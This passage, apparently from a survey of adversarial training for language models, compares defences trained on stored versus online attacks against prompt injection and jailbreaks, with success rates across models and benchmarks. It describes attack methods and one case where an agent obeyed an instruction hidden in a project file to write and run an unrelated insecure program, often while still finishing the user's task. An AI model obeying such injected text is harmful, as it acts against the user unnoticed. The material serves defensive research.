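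The strength of the stored attacks also matters with other training losses. Chen and colleagues put their injections into the training set of SecOPD, another defence, and left the rest unchanged. The success rate of the Genetic attack on Qwen3.6-27B fell from 86.7 to 34.4 per cent. On DTaP, a set of 1,838 realistic tasks with injections, the rate fell from 48.4 to 15.5 per cent.

How much protection a developer loses by storing the attacks is less clear. With SecPO, the attacks succeeded about as often against Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained online, as against Qwen3.6-27B. The rates for Llama were 12.3 per cent for Genetic, 12.2 for TAP and 7.0 for PISmith. With DPO, Genetic succeeded much less often against Llama (29.2 per cent) than against Qwen, while PISmith succeeded more often (23.5 per cent). The main experiments do not train the same model both ways, so differences between the two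 models could hide the effect of storage.

The protection also extended to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, although the training examples contained no agent tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the template-trained Qwen3.6-27B obeyed 2.2 per cent of the fixed injections, and an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time. After training on stored attacks with SecPO, the rates were 0 and 8.8 per cent. Average scores on six ordinary benchmarks were almost unchanged.

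All these low rates are for attackers who can query the model but don't have its weights. Chen and colleagues also report some improvement against white-box attacks, but they have published the weights, so anyone can look for stronger attacks.

### Stored and online perturbations compared

Dékány and colleagues trained the same models with stored and online attacks, this time against jailbreaks. Their method, MixAT, combines paraphrased harmful requests with small changes to the embeddings:

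$$\hat{x} = x' + \delta, \qquad x' \in \mathcal{R}(x), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

R(x) is the set of paraphrases of request x, and δ is a perturbation computed with ten gradient steps. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, so an ordinary user could not submit them, but training on them avoids the slow search over tokens. About half the training batches use paraphrases and the rest use the original requests, with perturbations added to both.

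In the stored version, Dékány and colleagues computed every attack on the original model before training. The paraphrases follow preset strategies and do not depend on the model under attack, so the main difference between the versions is probably whether the trainer recomputes δ. The experiment therefore closely resembles the image comparisons.

The table gives success rates in per cent on 40 harmful requests. Under "Any attack", a request counts as a success if at least one of seven tests, ranging from asking directly to GCG, gets a harmful answer.

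| Training | Zephyr-7B, paraphrases | Zephyr-7B, any attack | Llama 3 8B, paraphrases | Llama 3 8B, any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5 | 100 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 70.0 |
| Paraphrases and stored perturbations | 7.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 55.0 |
| Paraphrases and online perturbations | 0 | 15.0 | 0 | 25.0 |

Training only on paraphrases almost stopped paraphrase attacks but left both models vulnerable to other attacks. Training on stored perturbations made Zephyr-7B much more robust and helped Llama 3 8B less. Recomputing the perturbations reduced the number of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 10 to 6 for Zephyr-7B and from 22 to 10 for Llama 3 8B. The difference for Zephyr-7B is small for a test of 40 requests, but the difference for Llama 3 8B is more convincing.

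Training on a narrow set of prompts can also make some attacks more successful. After training only on paraphrases, Qwen2.5-32B gave harmful answers to 55 per cent of attacks from AutoDAN, another automated method, up from 17.5 per cent.

Adding token-level attacks to the online mixture improved robustness further but made training much slower. When Dékány and colleagues generated 10 per cent of Zephyr-7B's training attacks with GCG, the "any attack" rate fell from 15 to 7.5 per cent. Training time on one graphics card rose from about two hours to 16, even though they ran GCG for only a fifth as many steps as in testing.

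### Training the attacker as well

Another approach is to train a language model to write attacks while the defender learns to resist them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model in both roles and compared it with a defender trained similarly on a fixed set of attacks. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B, which gave harmful answers to 74.2 per cent of hostile prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection. The rate fell to 51.4 per cent after training on fixed attacks and to 27.2 per cent after training in both roles.

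Adding ordinary conversation examples to preserve the quality of the model's answers shrank the advantage, with rates of 50.5 and 37.2 per cent. Generating attacks during training took 44 to 48 per cent more time, a much smaller increase than GCG causes.

This comparison uses the same benchmark prompts for both defenders. Liu and colleagues also ran new attacks on the model trained in both roles, but not on the one trained on fixed attacks. Their results therefore show that changing the attacks during training helps a defender resist prompts written by other people, but they don't show how the two defenders compare against an attacker who adapts to each.

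Their experiments also show that a large set of prompts collected from an attacker trained against a static model may contain many versions of the same attack. The attacker trained this way used a single tactic in 86.3 per cent of its prompts. When the defender trained too, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

Some methods fall between training on stored attacks and online training. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the defender against a fixed attacker, then trains the attacker against a fixed defender. *CoER* (2026) trains the defender against both current and past attackers. This resembles ensemble adversarial training, which also mixes older sources of attacks with a changing one.

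*CoDeL* (2026), which also trains attacker and defender together, reports attack success rates of 8.1 and 12.4 per cent under two suites of adaptive attacks, compared with 18.9 and 17.5 per cent for Meta-SecAlign. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of training attacker and defender together, because the two defences also differ in other ways.

### How far the parallel with images goes

A language model can resist the attacks it was trained on and still fail against different ones, which is the problem that the discrepancy term describes for image classifiers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) attributes part of this failure to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) that models remain vulnerable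 even to requests in the past tense or another language.

The parallel also holds for attackers who have the model's weights. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) tested models that rank pieces of code by how well they match a query. Fine-tuning on a mixture that included attacked examples preserved search quality and reduced the effect of old attacks, but new attacks computed on the fine-tuned weights still worked well. Training on attacked examples alone protected better against white-box attacks but reduced the share of queries with a correct result in the top five from 88.0 to 42.6 per cent.

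PubDef's image classifier scored only 8.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 against an attack that made 1,000 queries per image, whereas Qwen3.6-27B, after training on stored injections, resisted about 87 per cent of attacks with 800 attempts. This may be because a model can learn a general rule against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues mark untrusted text as a separate kind of message, so the model can learn to ignore any instruction there, however an attacker words it. No such marker separates the perturbation from the picture in an image attack, or hostile wording from an ordinary request in a jailbreak.

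The rule is weakest when an injected instruction looks like part of the user's task. Chen and colleagues examined 140 successful attacks on DTaP and found that the attacks often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step. In one, a user asked the model to repair a software environment, and the model followed an instruction in a project file to write and run an unrelated program that used weak cryptography. In 75 of the 140 cases the model also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice that anything had gone wrong.

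Text attacks have no fixed perturbation budget within which to measure a defence's worst case. For small image networks, a solver can check every perturbation within the budget, but nobody can list every possible rewording of a request. A low attack success rate on a language model therefore means little unless the developer also reports which attacks they ran and how many attempts each one made.
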